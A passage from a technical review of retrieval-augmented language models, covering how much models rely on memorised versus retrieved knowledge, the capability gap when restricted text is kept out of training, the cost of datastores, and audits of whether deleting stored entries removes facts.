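| From a different collection, about news | 9.3 | 0.6 |

Larger models went back to memorised answers more often. The memorisation ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion, both for questions from the training set and for new questions with familiar answers.

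When a model answers "Germany" although the passage names Taiwan, the answer almost certainly comes from its weights, so an original answer is good evidence of retention. A substitute answer is weak evidence of forgetting, because the training with altered passages rewarded the model for reading the name in the passage and was not designed to make it forget Germany. The ratio fell because the model relied more on the passage, and the facts may have stayed in the weights, as in the second model of the Geneva example.

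An extractive reader, a model that can only select words from the passage, had a negligible ratio. It can't answer "Germany" when the word is missing from the passage, whatever its weights contain.

A low ratio can also mean that the model had no answer to remember. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answers to some of the questions with the lowest ratios. Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, but the model could read the true passage when it answered them.

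How much a model relies on its weights depends on how the developer trained it to read. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a reader trained with several passages per question and found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA. Longpre and colleagues found that the ratio rose when the training passages were less relevant. When passages often lack the answer, training encourages the model more strongly to memorize it.

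### Giving the model the wrong sources

Giving a model irrelevant sources is closer to removing its datastore than giving it false ones, because irrelevant sources aren't designed to suggest a competing answer. Carragher, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memorization and Retriever Performance in Retrieval-Augmented Vision-Language Models*, used this method with models that read both images and text. They replaced the one or two images needed for each question in the WebQA benchmark with randomly chosen wrong ones, then counted how many answers were still correct.

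OpenAI's GPT-4o got 17% right and Alibaba's Qwen2 got 26%. After fine-tuning on WebQA, Qwen2 got 45% right. MH-VoLTA, a model that the researchers built and fine-tuned for the task, reached 60%. The ratio of each model's accuracy with wrong images to its accuracy with the right ones was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.77 for the fine-tuned Qwen2 and 0.82 for MH-VoLTA, so the fine-tuned models kept most of their accuracy when given the wrong images.

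These figures overstate retention. The answers were yes or no, colours, shapes and numbers, so a model that has learned which answers are common can often guess correctly. Some images that WebQA labels as wrong also seem to support the right answer. But a wrong image can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when its weights store the right answer, which biases the figures towards understating retention.

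### Tracing an answer inside the network

In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) looked inside language models for the source of their answers. They gave Llama-2 (7 billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of". Each statement appeared once on its own and once after a short passage, written by GPT-4, that contained the answer.

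Their main method, causal tracing, takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the intact input, and the researchers save its internal vectors. In the second, they corrupt the words for the subject, here "The Space Needle", so that the correct answer becomes less likely. In the third, they repeat the corruption but put back one saved vector h. The indirect effect of h is the resulting recovery in the probability of the correct answer y:

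IE(h) = P_restored(y) − P_corrupted(y)

A large effect means that h carries information the model uses for its answer. The researchers focused on the feed-forward parts of the network, which process one token at a time and which earlier work had linked to factual recall. Across 50 prompts, the average effect at the last token of the subject in Llama-2 was 0.2 without a passage and 0.0375 with one, about a fifth as large. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with about 1,200 prompts, reports that the effect fell roughly tenfold for Llama-2 and 35-fold for Phi-2.

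The comparison may exaggerate the fall. Wadhwa and colleagues corrupted only the subject when there was no passage, but corrupted the passage too when there was one. Restoring one vector of the subject can't repair a corrupted passage, so it might recover less even if the model still used its weights.

In a second test, Ghosh and colleagues blocked attention from the last token, where the model produces its answer, to the subject. With a passage present, this lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer word in the passage lowered it by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. They give the same two percentages for blocking attention to the subject without a passage, so it is unclear which intervention these figures describe.

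Even if every figure is right, these experiments measure only reliance. The researchers used the same weights with and without the passage, so retention could not have changed. The passage only reduced the memorised answer's influence on the output. If a company found the same effect in its assistant, it would still have no evidence that deleting the surgeon's article also removed information about him from the weights.

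More recent models show signs of using both their weights and retrieved text in the same computation. In *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They first recorded each model's answer without a passage, then gave it a passage containing a different, correct answer, and finally a version containing a false one. In each layer, they added up the attention between the passage's answer and other parts of the input. Attention between the passage's answer and the words that prompt the reply began to rise about a quarter of the way through the network and fell in the last quarter.

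Researchers interpret the deepest layers as a stage where knowledge from the passage competes with knowledge from the weights. They also identified neurons associated with each source, and switching some of them off changed which source the model relied on. A model's reliance on each source can therefore shift without retraining, so an assistant that follows its passages today may answer from its weights after a change to the prompt or the surrounding software.

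### How restricted text reaches the weights

A developer can keep the surgeon's article out of the training files and still end up with its content in the weights.

**Quotations and summaries.** Text with an open licence may repeat the article, and filters that compare whole documents can miss this. Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that had a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more with a test document. This is the number of 13-token sequences that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. To keep the arithmetic simple, count words instead of tokens. The 600-word article contains 588 such sequences. A 3,000-word blog post that quotes the article in full contains 2,988, including those 588, so the similarity is

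588 / 2,988 ≈ 0.2

and the filter keeps the post. Dividing by the article's own 588 sequences would give 1 and reveal the quotation. But neither calculation would find a summary in different words, which can disclose the suspension just as well.

**Encoders and annotators.** A general-purpose encoder that the company bought may already have trained on the article. Switching retrieval off can't reveal this, because that also stops the encoder from running. The company would have to compare the encoder's rankings with those of an encoder trained without the article. The language model trains on what an annotator writes, so an LMLM annotator that has memorized the article could label a neutral sentence about the surgeon with the relation "Suspended By", and the language model would learn to predict that label.

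Companies often improve an assistant by fine-tuning it on logged questions and answers. The experiments with false passages suggest that this stores answers in the weights even when the training examples include the passages. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models that always had a passage to read. Given a false passage, the models returned to a memorised answer more often if it had occurred in the training set (27.1%) than if it had not (1.5%). Answers in the training set are probably also better known in general, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

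Removing the withdrawn passages from the logs but keeping the answers would probably make matters worse. The model could no longer copy "Geneva" from its input, so training would have to change the weights more to make the answer likely.

**Distillation.** Some developers deliberately turn a store into weights, because a network needs no index or search at run time. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He et al., 2026) describes an earlier system, MLP Memory, which trains a network to reproduce the kNN-LM store's predictions. At run time, the system mixes the network's probabilities with the language model's, as kNN-LM does, but an operator has no stored pairs to delete.

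Han and colleagues propose an alternative, ResMem. A frozen language model, Mistral 7B, first reads each training text together with related passages that BM25 has found, and the program saves its predictions. A second network, the memory, has 1.54 billion weights. It learns to adjust the language model's scores so that, without the passages, the two together make nearly the same predictions. Training also rewards the memory for predicting the actual next token of the text. At run time, the score for each possible token is

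z = z_base + γ · s

where z_base comes from the language model, s from the memory, and γ sets the memory's strength.

Adding a memory trained on English Wikipedia raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, from 32.8 to 34.5 across five question-answering collections. In a separate comparison on the same 38,627 questions, the memory corrected 704 wrong answers and made 381 right answers wrong.

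Setting γ to 0 restores the original language model exactly, so the operator can still withdraw the whole collection at once. Withdrawing a single article requires retraining the memory or approximate unlearning. The surgeon's article may also have been part of the language model's input when it predicted other texts. If so, the saved predictions for those texts depend on the article too, and the operator would have to recompute them before retraining.

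Physically erasing the data also involves more files. Training ResMem on about one sixty-fourth of Wikipedia left 27 gibibytes of saved predictions and another 5 of text and index. These files were no longer needed at run time, but they contained the passages themselves and predictions for every position in the training text.

It is possible to put documents into weights and keep them separate. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined parametric RAG, which trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each document. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the k most relevant documents and adds their adapters to the model's weights θ:

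θ′ = θ + Δθ_1 + … + Δθ_k

Deleting the article's adapter removes it from this sum, much as deleting a document removes its term in REPLUG. The operator also has to delete the adapter's training examples, because they include several rewrites of the article, along with questions and answers about it, all written by a language model.

Training and storing an adapter for every document takes a lot of compute and storage, and the variants that need less give up some of the separation between documents. DyP-RAG uses one network to convert any document into an adapter, and that network is trained on the adapters of earlier documents. PolyP-RAG encodes a whole collection into a few shared adapters, so no article has its own adapter. Tang and colleagues found that adapters alone did not consistently beat ordinary retrieval. Using adapters and retrieved text together worked best, but the operator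 then has to delete an article from both.

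## The capability gap between retrieval-backed and dense models

A model that isn't trained on restricted text misses the general patterns in that text as well as the specific facts. For example, training on hospital news teaches a model how such articles are worded, what usually follows a suspension, and which claims about a hospital are plausible. A datastore can supply the articles when the model runs, but the model may still lack what it would have learned from training on thousands of them.

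Measuring this loss requires three systems: a dense model trained on everything, a model trained without the restricted text, and the second model with the restricted text in a datastore. Suppose they answer 70%, 50% and 65% of a set of medical questions correctly. The datastore recovers 15 of the 20 lost points, and the remaining 5 are the capability gap. Most of the experiments below add a datastore to a model that has already trained on similar text, or on the stored text itself, and report the improvement, which doesn't measure this gap.

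### Small models with large stores

Early results suggested the gap was small. Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO predicted the Pile about as well as the dense models GPT-3 (OpenAI) and Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), with a twenty-fifth of their weights. Retrieval helped models with 150 million to 7 billion weights by a similar amount, roughly as much as making them ten times larger. But tests with retrieval switched off showed that RETRO's weights had learned no less than a dense model's, and part of the gain from retrieval came from copying retrieved text.

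Izacard and colleagues compared how well models answer questions. After training on only 64 example questions, Atlas, with 11 billion weights, answered 42.4% of Natural Questions correctly. That was almost 3 points more than Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion weights. With an index of Wikipedia alone, Atlas reached 45.1%. The benchmark suits a datastore because its answers are short facts that annotators took from Wikipedia.

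RETRO and Atlas both needed special training. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) instead used ordinary in-context retrieval with models that other organisations had already trained. Its datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens. About 83% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. The system puts the three best passages before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The middle column gives the best result with a datastore built from a single source.

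| Test | No store | Best single-source store | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 64.1 | 72.9 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 39.8 | 39.4 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

SILO gave each kind of text its own store and left open whether one combined store would work. Here, a combined store performed about as well as the best specialised store on every test, because the search tended to find passages from the relevant sources by itself.

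Adding a datastore improved factual question answering much more than exam performance. With fewer than 100 billion tokens in its datastore, the 7-billion-parameter model already beat two stronger models without one, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On the exam benchmarks MMLU and MedQA, adding a datastore did not make a smaller model outperform a larger one.

The quality of a model's training also mattered. Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights stayed close to random guessing on both exams even with retrieval, while OLMo models, which were trained on more and better text, improved. Both families benefited similarly on the factual questions. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model learns to extract simple facts from a passage early in training, but must become more capable before passages help it reason.

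### Facts, reasoning and fluent writing

kNN-LM shows most clearly why facts are easier to move into a store. It can only contribute tokens that followed similar contexts. "The surgeon trained in" has the same correct continuation wherever it occurs, so a matching context supplies it. A calculation is different. Suppose the text is "The ward had 14 nurses and 5 left, so it now has", and the nearest stored sentence begins "The ward had 12 nurses and 4 left". The contexts are very similar, but the stored next word is "8" and the correct one is "9".

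Suppose the correct answer is "9". The model alone gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.1, while the store gives "9" a probability of 0 and "8" a probability of 0.7. If the store has a weight of 0.25, the combined probabilities are 0.45 for "9" and 0.25 for "8", so the system still favors the correct answer. At a weight of 0.65, which Khandelwal and colleagues found best when the store held a different kind of text from the training data, "9" drops to 0.21 and "8" rises to 0.49. This is a particular problem when a developer withholds a whole domain from training, because the model predicts that domain poorly and the store needs a high weight, which also lets the store's errors outweigh the model's correct arithmetic.

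Fluent writing raises another difficulty, which perplexity can hide because it is an average. In the Geneva example, the store raised the probability of the right word from 0.05 to 0.23, which lowers that word's error, −log p, by about 1.53. When none of the neighbours supplies the right word, the system keeps only three quarters of the model's own probability, and the error rises by 0.29. Now suppose that one word in five is like "Geneva" and the other four are of the second kind. The average error falls by

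(1.53 − 4 × 0.29) / 5 ≈ 0.07

and perplexity improves by about 7%, even though the store made four words out of five harder to predict. Perplexity tests also supply the correct preceding text at every step. When the system writes by itself, a badly chosen word becomes part of the context for the next search.

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, cite earlier studies in which retrieval did not improve open-ended writing and either did not improve or even worsened performance on reasoning tasks. They dispute the conclusion about reasoning, arguing that the earlier datastores were too narrow, too small or too unwieldy to use.

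In-context retrieval also avoids the problem with the nurses, at least in principle. The passage goes through the model's layers along with the question, so a capable model can take the method from a worked solution and apply it to different numbers.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues built CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words. They filtered its web pages from 894 billion words down to 172 billion and added educational text, mathematics, scientific papers, books, code and discussion forums. They removed paragraphs that closely matched a test question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with up to ten retrieved passages. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. MATH contains competition problems, AGI Eval contains questions from tests such as the SAT, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

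| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone | With CompactDS | Llama 3.3 70B alone | With CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |
| Average of the benchmarks, including MMLU | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 | 71.2 |

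Retrieval can clearly help on reasoning benchmarks, but it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 6.8 points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by only 2.4. The larger model did worse with retrieval on all three parts of GPQA. Without retrieval, the larger model averaged 20.5 points more than the smaller one, about three times what the smaller model gained from its datastore. The smaller model with a datastore therefore remained almost 14 points behind the larger model without one.

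Better passages might narrow the difference. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues retrieved 100 passages per question and kept the three that most raised the model's probability for the correct answer. The smaller model's average on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval rose from 55.0 to 71.2, just above the larger model's 70.1. An assistant can't select passages this way because it doesn't have the answer. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, Emadi (2026) lists three recurring problems in such comparisons, one of which is relying on information that a deployed system won't have.

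Very small models gain little on reasoning even from in-context retrieval. Singh and colleagues tested a model with 1 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and adding retrieved passages hardly changed its results. The passages were often worksheets, forum posts or product listings. Occasionally one supplied a useful fact, such as the number of pints in a gallon, but the model still had to do the calculation.

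### Retrieving the training text again

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, asked how much useful information training leaves behind. They trained models with five different amounts of computation on a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens, then used the same collection as the store. To express the benefit as extra training, they fitted a curve to the MMLU scores of the models without retrieval:

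y = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 · (log₁₀ x − log₁₀(2.48 × 10²²))))

Here y is the share of correct answers and x is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 0.25 is the score from guessing among four options, and the curve levels off at 0.94, an estimate of the best achievable score. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6% with retrieval. The curve reaches 60.6% at 2.98 × 10²² operations, so retrieval raised the score as much as using 5.3 times as many training operations would have.

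| Training operations | MMLU without retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 1.90 × 10²² | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 7.04 × 10²² | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 1.74 × 10²³ | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 7.34 × 10²³ | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

The multiplier averages about five, but the benefit was smallest for the model with the most training. The multiplier also excludes the computation used to search for and read the passages. Leaked test questions explain little of the gain on MMLU. Although 14.1% of the questions appeared in the collection, removing the overlapping documents barely changed the result.

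These models had trained on the text in their store, which matters for revocation. Deleting the whole store would return the largest model to 76.3%, the score of a model trained on all of that text rather than one trained without it.

Fang and colleagues also gave the store to Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, rose from 1.5% to 74.0%. Its score on MMLU rose from 71.6% to 82.1%, but the higher score used a majority vote over several attempts, which alone raised the score to 75.3%. The larger gain on SimpleQA fits the results for limited-memory models, which also gained most on rare facts. The SimpleQA gain does not show how much search would help a 2026 frontier model, which may already know many more of the answers.

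### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training and store size together. They trained models with 30 million, 136 million, 233 million, 728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They trained the largest on at most 75 billion. The stores contained up to 20 billion tokens from the same collection, either held out from the training data or reused from it.

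Their measure of loss, L, is the perplexity of the correct answer, averaged over characters instead of tokens. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and R the number of stored tokens. Without a store, the loss follows a standard scaling law:

P(N, D) = A (N/10⁹)^−α + B (D/10⁹)^−β + L₀

Larger models and more training both reduce the first two terms, and L₀ is the loss that remains. Retrieval subtracts a further term:

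L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C (N/10⁹)^−δ ((D/N)/10)^−ζ log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

C sets the overall size of the benefit. Larger models benefit less if δ is positive, and models with more training per weight benefit less if ζ is positive. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large store adds about the same benefit.

For Natural Questions, the fitted values are C = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 10⁶. Take a model with 1 billion weights, ten training tokens per weight and one stored token per weight. Both powers equal 1, so retrieval lowers the loss by

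0.01321 × ln(1 + 10⁶) ≈ 0.01321 × 13.82 ≈ 0.18

For a model with 3 billion weights and the same ratios, the reduction is

0.01321 × 3^−0.604 × ln(1 + 3 × 10⁶) ≈ 0.01321 × 0.515 × 14.91 ≈ 0.10

Training the smaller model on 100 tokens per weight instead of 10 would also cut its benefit to about 0.10. Making its store 20 times larger would add only 0.04, which agrees with the measurements across all the benchmarks, where one stored token per weight already gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain.

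The formula is unreliable outside the range of the experiments. The value of η is the highest the researchers allowed, and the data do not show how large a store must be before it helps. Taken literally, the formula implies that a store of one million tokens provides half the benefit of a store of one billion. For a model with 100 billion weights and the same ratios, it predicts a reduction of only 0.015, but no model in the study had more than 3 billion weights.

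A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to the error rate on six multiple-choice benchmarks, both δ and ζ became negative. Larger models with more training therefore gained more in accuracy, although smaller ones had mostly gained more in likelihood.

The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends on the competing answers. Suppose retrieval raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 3%, and for a wrong answer from 4% to 8%. The right answer is now three times as likely, but the model still picks the wrong one. If a larger model's probability for the right answer rises from 30% to 35% while a wrong answer stays at 33%, the model switches to the right answer.

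This pattern and the opposite one in larger models, where retrieval helped the stronger ones less, could both be true at different scales. Up to 3 billion weights, models may still be getting better at using passages, while much larger models already know more of the answers. No single experiment here covers the whole range.

In models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from the training text gave 72–92% of the gain from retrieving from held-out text. The advantage of held-out text was largest for lightly trained models and generally shrank toward zero with more training. Most of the benefit therefore came from supplying text when it was needed, whether or not the model had trained on it.

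### What a store costs to run

A store requires extra resources both before and after the system goes into use. Singh and colleagues estimate that training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and that embedding a store of R tokens takes 2N_eR, where N_e is the number of weights in the encoder. Their encoder has 8 billion weights, so embedding 20 billion tokens took about a quarter as much computation as training the largest model. For the smallest model, embedding its store took almost 12 times as much computation as training. Shao and colleagues used an encoder with 177 million weights. By the same formulas, embedding a token with it takes less than 1% of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-weight model on that token.

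Each question then takes extra computation, because the system has to embed it and the model has to read the passages. For the model with 1 billion weights and five passages, this takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations per question. A million questions add 2% to the computation used for training, and about 49 million would double it. Emadi therefore argues that a comparison should count development, updates and the expected number of queries together. A company that answers a few thousand questions a day might save by using a small model with a store, while a popular public service might not.

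Memory can be a bigger obstacle than computation. CompactDS has 1.9 billion passages, each with a vector of 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, the vectors take

1.9 × 10⁹ × 768 × 4 bytes ≈ 5.8 terabytes

Lyu and colleagues keep a compressed index in 456 gigabytes of memory, whereas they say MassiveDS needs over 12 terabytes. They use the index to find up to 1,000 candidates, which a second, more accurate encoder ranks using full vectors stored on disk. The search takes less than a second on one machine. Compressing the index further, to 125 gigabytes, lowered the average score by one point. Search time need not be a problem even for very large stores. RETRO searched about 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds, and it searches only once for every 64 tokens it generates.

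A growing store can also make answers worse. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 500 questions about a fictional company as its archive grew from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. The archive contained all the documents needed for the answers from the start. The table shows a combined score for correctness and completeness. In the last column, a language model uses tools to search and read the files itself.

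| Documents | BM25 | Embedding search | Model searching the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 |
| 21,614 | 64.9 | 44.2 | 62.6 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 |

In the MassiveDS experiments, by contrast, a larger store usually helped because the added text could contain answers that the smaller store lacked. A company archive may grow in either way.

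BM25's lead is convenient for revocation because BM25 has no encoder that could have trained on a withdrawn article. On the smallest archive, it also used only about 5,800 tokens per question, compared with 226,000 for the model that searched the files. However, the embedding search used an encoder with only 0.6 billion weights, and a stronger one might do better.

### Withholding a whole domain

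These results don't establish how large the capability gap is for a system designed for revocation. Singh and colleagues separated training text from stored text, but both were random parts of the same web collection. If a held-out page reports the surgeon's suspension, another page in the training data may report it too. Even if none does, the model has trained on plenty of other hospital news and can interpret the held-out page.

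A developer who wants to be able to revoke a domain has to keep all of it out of the training data. The store then contains much more that is new to the model, so retrieval might help more than it did in these experiments. But the model may also lack the vocabulary and background knowledge to understand what it retrieves. SILO had this difficulty with news and emails, and most of its remaining gap to Pythia came from the language model rather than the search. The finding that reused text keeps 72–92% of the gain is therefore not a basis for predicting what happens when a model has never seen the subject.

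SILO, with 1.3 billion parameters, remains the closest to a direct test of a model that trains without a domain and receives it from a datastore. Comma has 7 billion parameters and trained on openly licensed text, but its developers did not give it a datastore. RETRO, Atlas and the models in the experiments with MassiveDS, CompactDS and DCLM all trained on broad collections with no domain withheld. None of this work tests the approach at frontier scale.

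A larger test could also identify the cause of any gap. Researchers could train two models of the same size, one with medical text and one without, and give both the same medical store. For some questions, they could skip the search and put the right passage into the input by hand. If the model trained without medical text then caught up, the search would be the cause of the gap, and a better encoder or index could fix it. If that model still fell behind, it would lack something it could only have learned by training on medical text.

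## Whether a deleted entry stops affecting answers

Min and colleagues guarantee that text removed from SILO's datastore won't contribute to any prediction. That guarantee holds for the surgeon's article if the company's language model and encoder never trained on it and the operator has deleted all of its chunks.

The guarantee covers the deleted entry but not the fact it stated. In the Geneva example, another newspaper's version still supported the answer after the article was deleted. This is compatible with influence removal, but a surgeon who wants the assistant to stop answering the question would consider the deletion a failure.

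### An audit of deletion in LMLM

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (Raeesi and Roed, 2026) measures how often the released LMLM with 382 million weights still gives a fact after that fact's entry is deleted. The single p-value from Zhao and colleagues' TOFU test can't show whether such an answer came from the weights or from another entry.

To separate the two, Raeesi and Roed asked about each fact under three conditions:

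- **Store intact:** the database contains the fact and retrieval is on.
- **Deleted, retrieval on:** they have deleted the fact, but the model can still search the remaining entries.
- **Deleted, retrieval off:** the model has to answer from its weights.

Let o be the correct answer to a question about fact f, and let Y be the model's answer under a given condition. Parametric leakage is

L(f) = 1 if Y(f, deleted, retrieval off) = o, and 0 otherwise

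Retrieval-mediated correctness is

R(f) = 1 if Y(f, deleted, retrieval on) = o and Y(f, deleted, retrieval off) ≠ o, and 0 otherwise

Three invented facts show how the classification works.

| Deleted fact | Store intact | Deleted, retrieval on | Deleted, retrieval off | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon trained in Geneva | Geneva | Geneva | Vienna | 0 | 1 |
| The hospital is in Switzerland | Switzerland | Switzerland | Switzerland | 1 | 0 |
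| The surgeon was born in 1971 | 1971 | 1968 | 1980 | 0 | 0 |

The model can't name Geneva by itself, so another entry must have supplied it, perhaps (the surgeon's residency, City) → Geneva. It can name Switzerland without the store, either from memory or by guessing from the hospital's name. For the birth year, the search returned another doctor's entry, and the answer is wrong with or without retrieval. Averaged over the three facts, L and R are each one third, so the system still answers two of the three questions correctly after deletion.

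For each real deletion, Raeesi and Roed removed the triple and all of its aliases, which are triples whose subject, relation and object all match it under a list of alternative names. They then checked that no equivalent triple remained. They tested 100 facts from the released LMLM database and 1,938 from twelve small databases of their own, which cover countries, politicians and sports in four versions each. The paper reports 12,228 deletions because it counts each of these 2,038 facts six times, once for each phrasing of the question.

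The Base version stores each fact once. Alias stores it only under alternative names. Collision adds similar entries with a different answer, such as (United States, Largest City) → New York City beside the entry for the capital. Noise adds entries that lead to the same answer by another route, such as (Government of United States, Seat of Government) → Washington, D.C.

### How much survived

Across all tests, L was 0.11%, or about 14 answers, so nearly all correct answers after deletion depended on retrieval. In the table, L + R is the share still correct after deletion, and the last column is that share divided by the share correct before deletion.

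| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion (%) | After as a share of before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | 46 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Base | 33 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Alias | 33 | 6.2 | 19 |
| Collision | 46 | 7.2 | 16 |
| Noise | 33 | 13.6 | 41 |

The 13.6% accuracy for Noise after deletion is roughly two fifths of the accuracy with the store intact, when the system answered only a third of the questions correctly. This ratio compares two averages and doesn't track individual facts, so some answers that were correct after deletion may have been wrong before it.

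The results behind the average also varied widely by subject. Three of the twelve custom databases, including the Noise version for politicians, produced almost no correct answers even with the store intact, so deletion had almost nothing to remove. In the Noise version for countries, 23% to 46% of answers survived deletion, depending on the phrasing. For direct questions about countries, the F1 score fell only from 63% to 47%.

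### Weaknesses of the audit

Raeesi and Roed also report a "retrieval artifact rate", which counts correct answers given with retrieval on when no retrieved entry is equivalent to the deleted fact. This rate almost exactly equals R in every database. The paper proves that the two must be equal once deletion is complete and L is zero, because no equivalent entry is then left to retrieve and every correct answer counts both as an artifact and towards R. The match therefore confirms that the deletion procedure removed what it was meant to remove, but it is not independent evidence that similar entries supply the surviving answers.

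The worst case also depends partly on how a fact is defined. An entry that gives Washington as the seat of the American government states the deleted fact in other words. The procedure kept it because its subject and relation weren't on the list of aliases, but a careful operator would probably have deleted it. The Noise result therefore measures how much survives deletion when the operator defines a fact too narrowly.

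The figure for L may be too low. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected one exactly, and a value returned by the database matches more easily than text the model writes itself. A model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris, which lies on the Seine" might be marked wrong. In the Base version for countries, when the model continued a sentence without retrieval, its output contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers, yet L was zero. On Zhao and colleagues' looser T-REx test, the 382M model still scored 38.5% without its database. Some of those correct answers were guesses, but the contrast shows how much L depends on the scoring.

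The audited version was set to return the closest entry instead of "unknown" even when no entry was similar enough to the query, which probably increased R. This may explain the surviving answers in the Base databases, for example because two politicians belonged to the same party.

The audit is a preprint that tested one small model and one search method, with a test on the full released database left to future work. The 0.7% comes from four correct answers out of 600, and a larger collection might contain more entries that reveal a deleted fact.

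### Copies, summaries and graphs

An ordinary company store is more like the Noise databases than the Base ones, because it may hold the same article as a web page, a PDF and an email attachment. Byte-by-byte comparison can find identical files, but finding a reworded version requires a similarity search, and a model or a person must then decide whether that version states the same fact.

Many systems also write new entries based on old ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, found that their deletion methods typically remove one representation of a record and leave the summaries and embeddings derived from it. Some systems only lower the priority of old memories, so some questions can still retrieve them.

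One solution is to record where each derived entry came from. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that links every summary and graph entry to its sources and counts how many remain. The system deletes a digest of hospital news if the withdrawn article was its only source, but keeps it if the digest also used another report. The remaining digest may still contain a sentence that came only from the withdrawn article, so counting sources for the whole digest isn't enough.

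This problem is worse in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things and often include summaries of related facts. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, had a language model build such a graph from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which had been retracted. A search counted as contaminated if its top results included an item that the model would not produce without the retracted abstracts. Before cleaning, 32.2% of searches were contaminated. Deleting the facts extracted directly from the retracted papers, as deployed systems do, reduced this only to 28.0%, because inferred links and summaries remained.

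Choudhary then had the model record, for each item, the sets of source statements that would each be enough to support it. After a retraction, a program keeps an item only if at least one of its sets is still complete. To check the records, Choudhary removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. The records agreed with this test 68% of the time for decisions that two names refer to the same thing, but only 33% of the time for summaries, where the errors left in text that should have been removed. When the model instead recorded evidence for each sentence of a summary, agreement rose to 100% on 61 sentences. Agreement was 88% in a second test, which removed a type of relation instead of whole papers.

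The samples are small and come from a single-author workshop preprint. The test is also insufficient for revocation, because the model might reproduce a sentence from its own weights even though no remaining source supports it. Choudhary notes that erasure requires a stricter test, which checks whether the remaining sources support the text.

The simplest alternative is to rebuild the graph from the remaining documents. This meets the standard of influence removal if the model that builds the graph never trained on the withdrawn documents either. The standard compares probability distributions, so it allows for random variation between rebuilds. Choudhary argues that rebuilding still doesn't work as a repair when the model's output varies from run to run, because it is hard to tell which changes a deletion caused. Two graphs built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while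 leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. Rebuilding also takes more computation and changes entries unrelated to the deletion.

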